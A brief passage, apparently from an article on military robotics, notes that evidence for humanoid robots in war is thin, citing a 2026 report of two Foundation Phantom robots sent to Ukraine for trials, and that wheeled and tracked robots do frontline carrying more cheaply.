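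There is much less evidence for humanoids. Time magazine reported in 2026 that the American start-up Foundation had sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials. A trial of two robots can show little about what an army could do with thousands. For now, wheeled and tracked robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers at the front more cheaply and need far fewer actuators.
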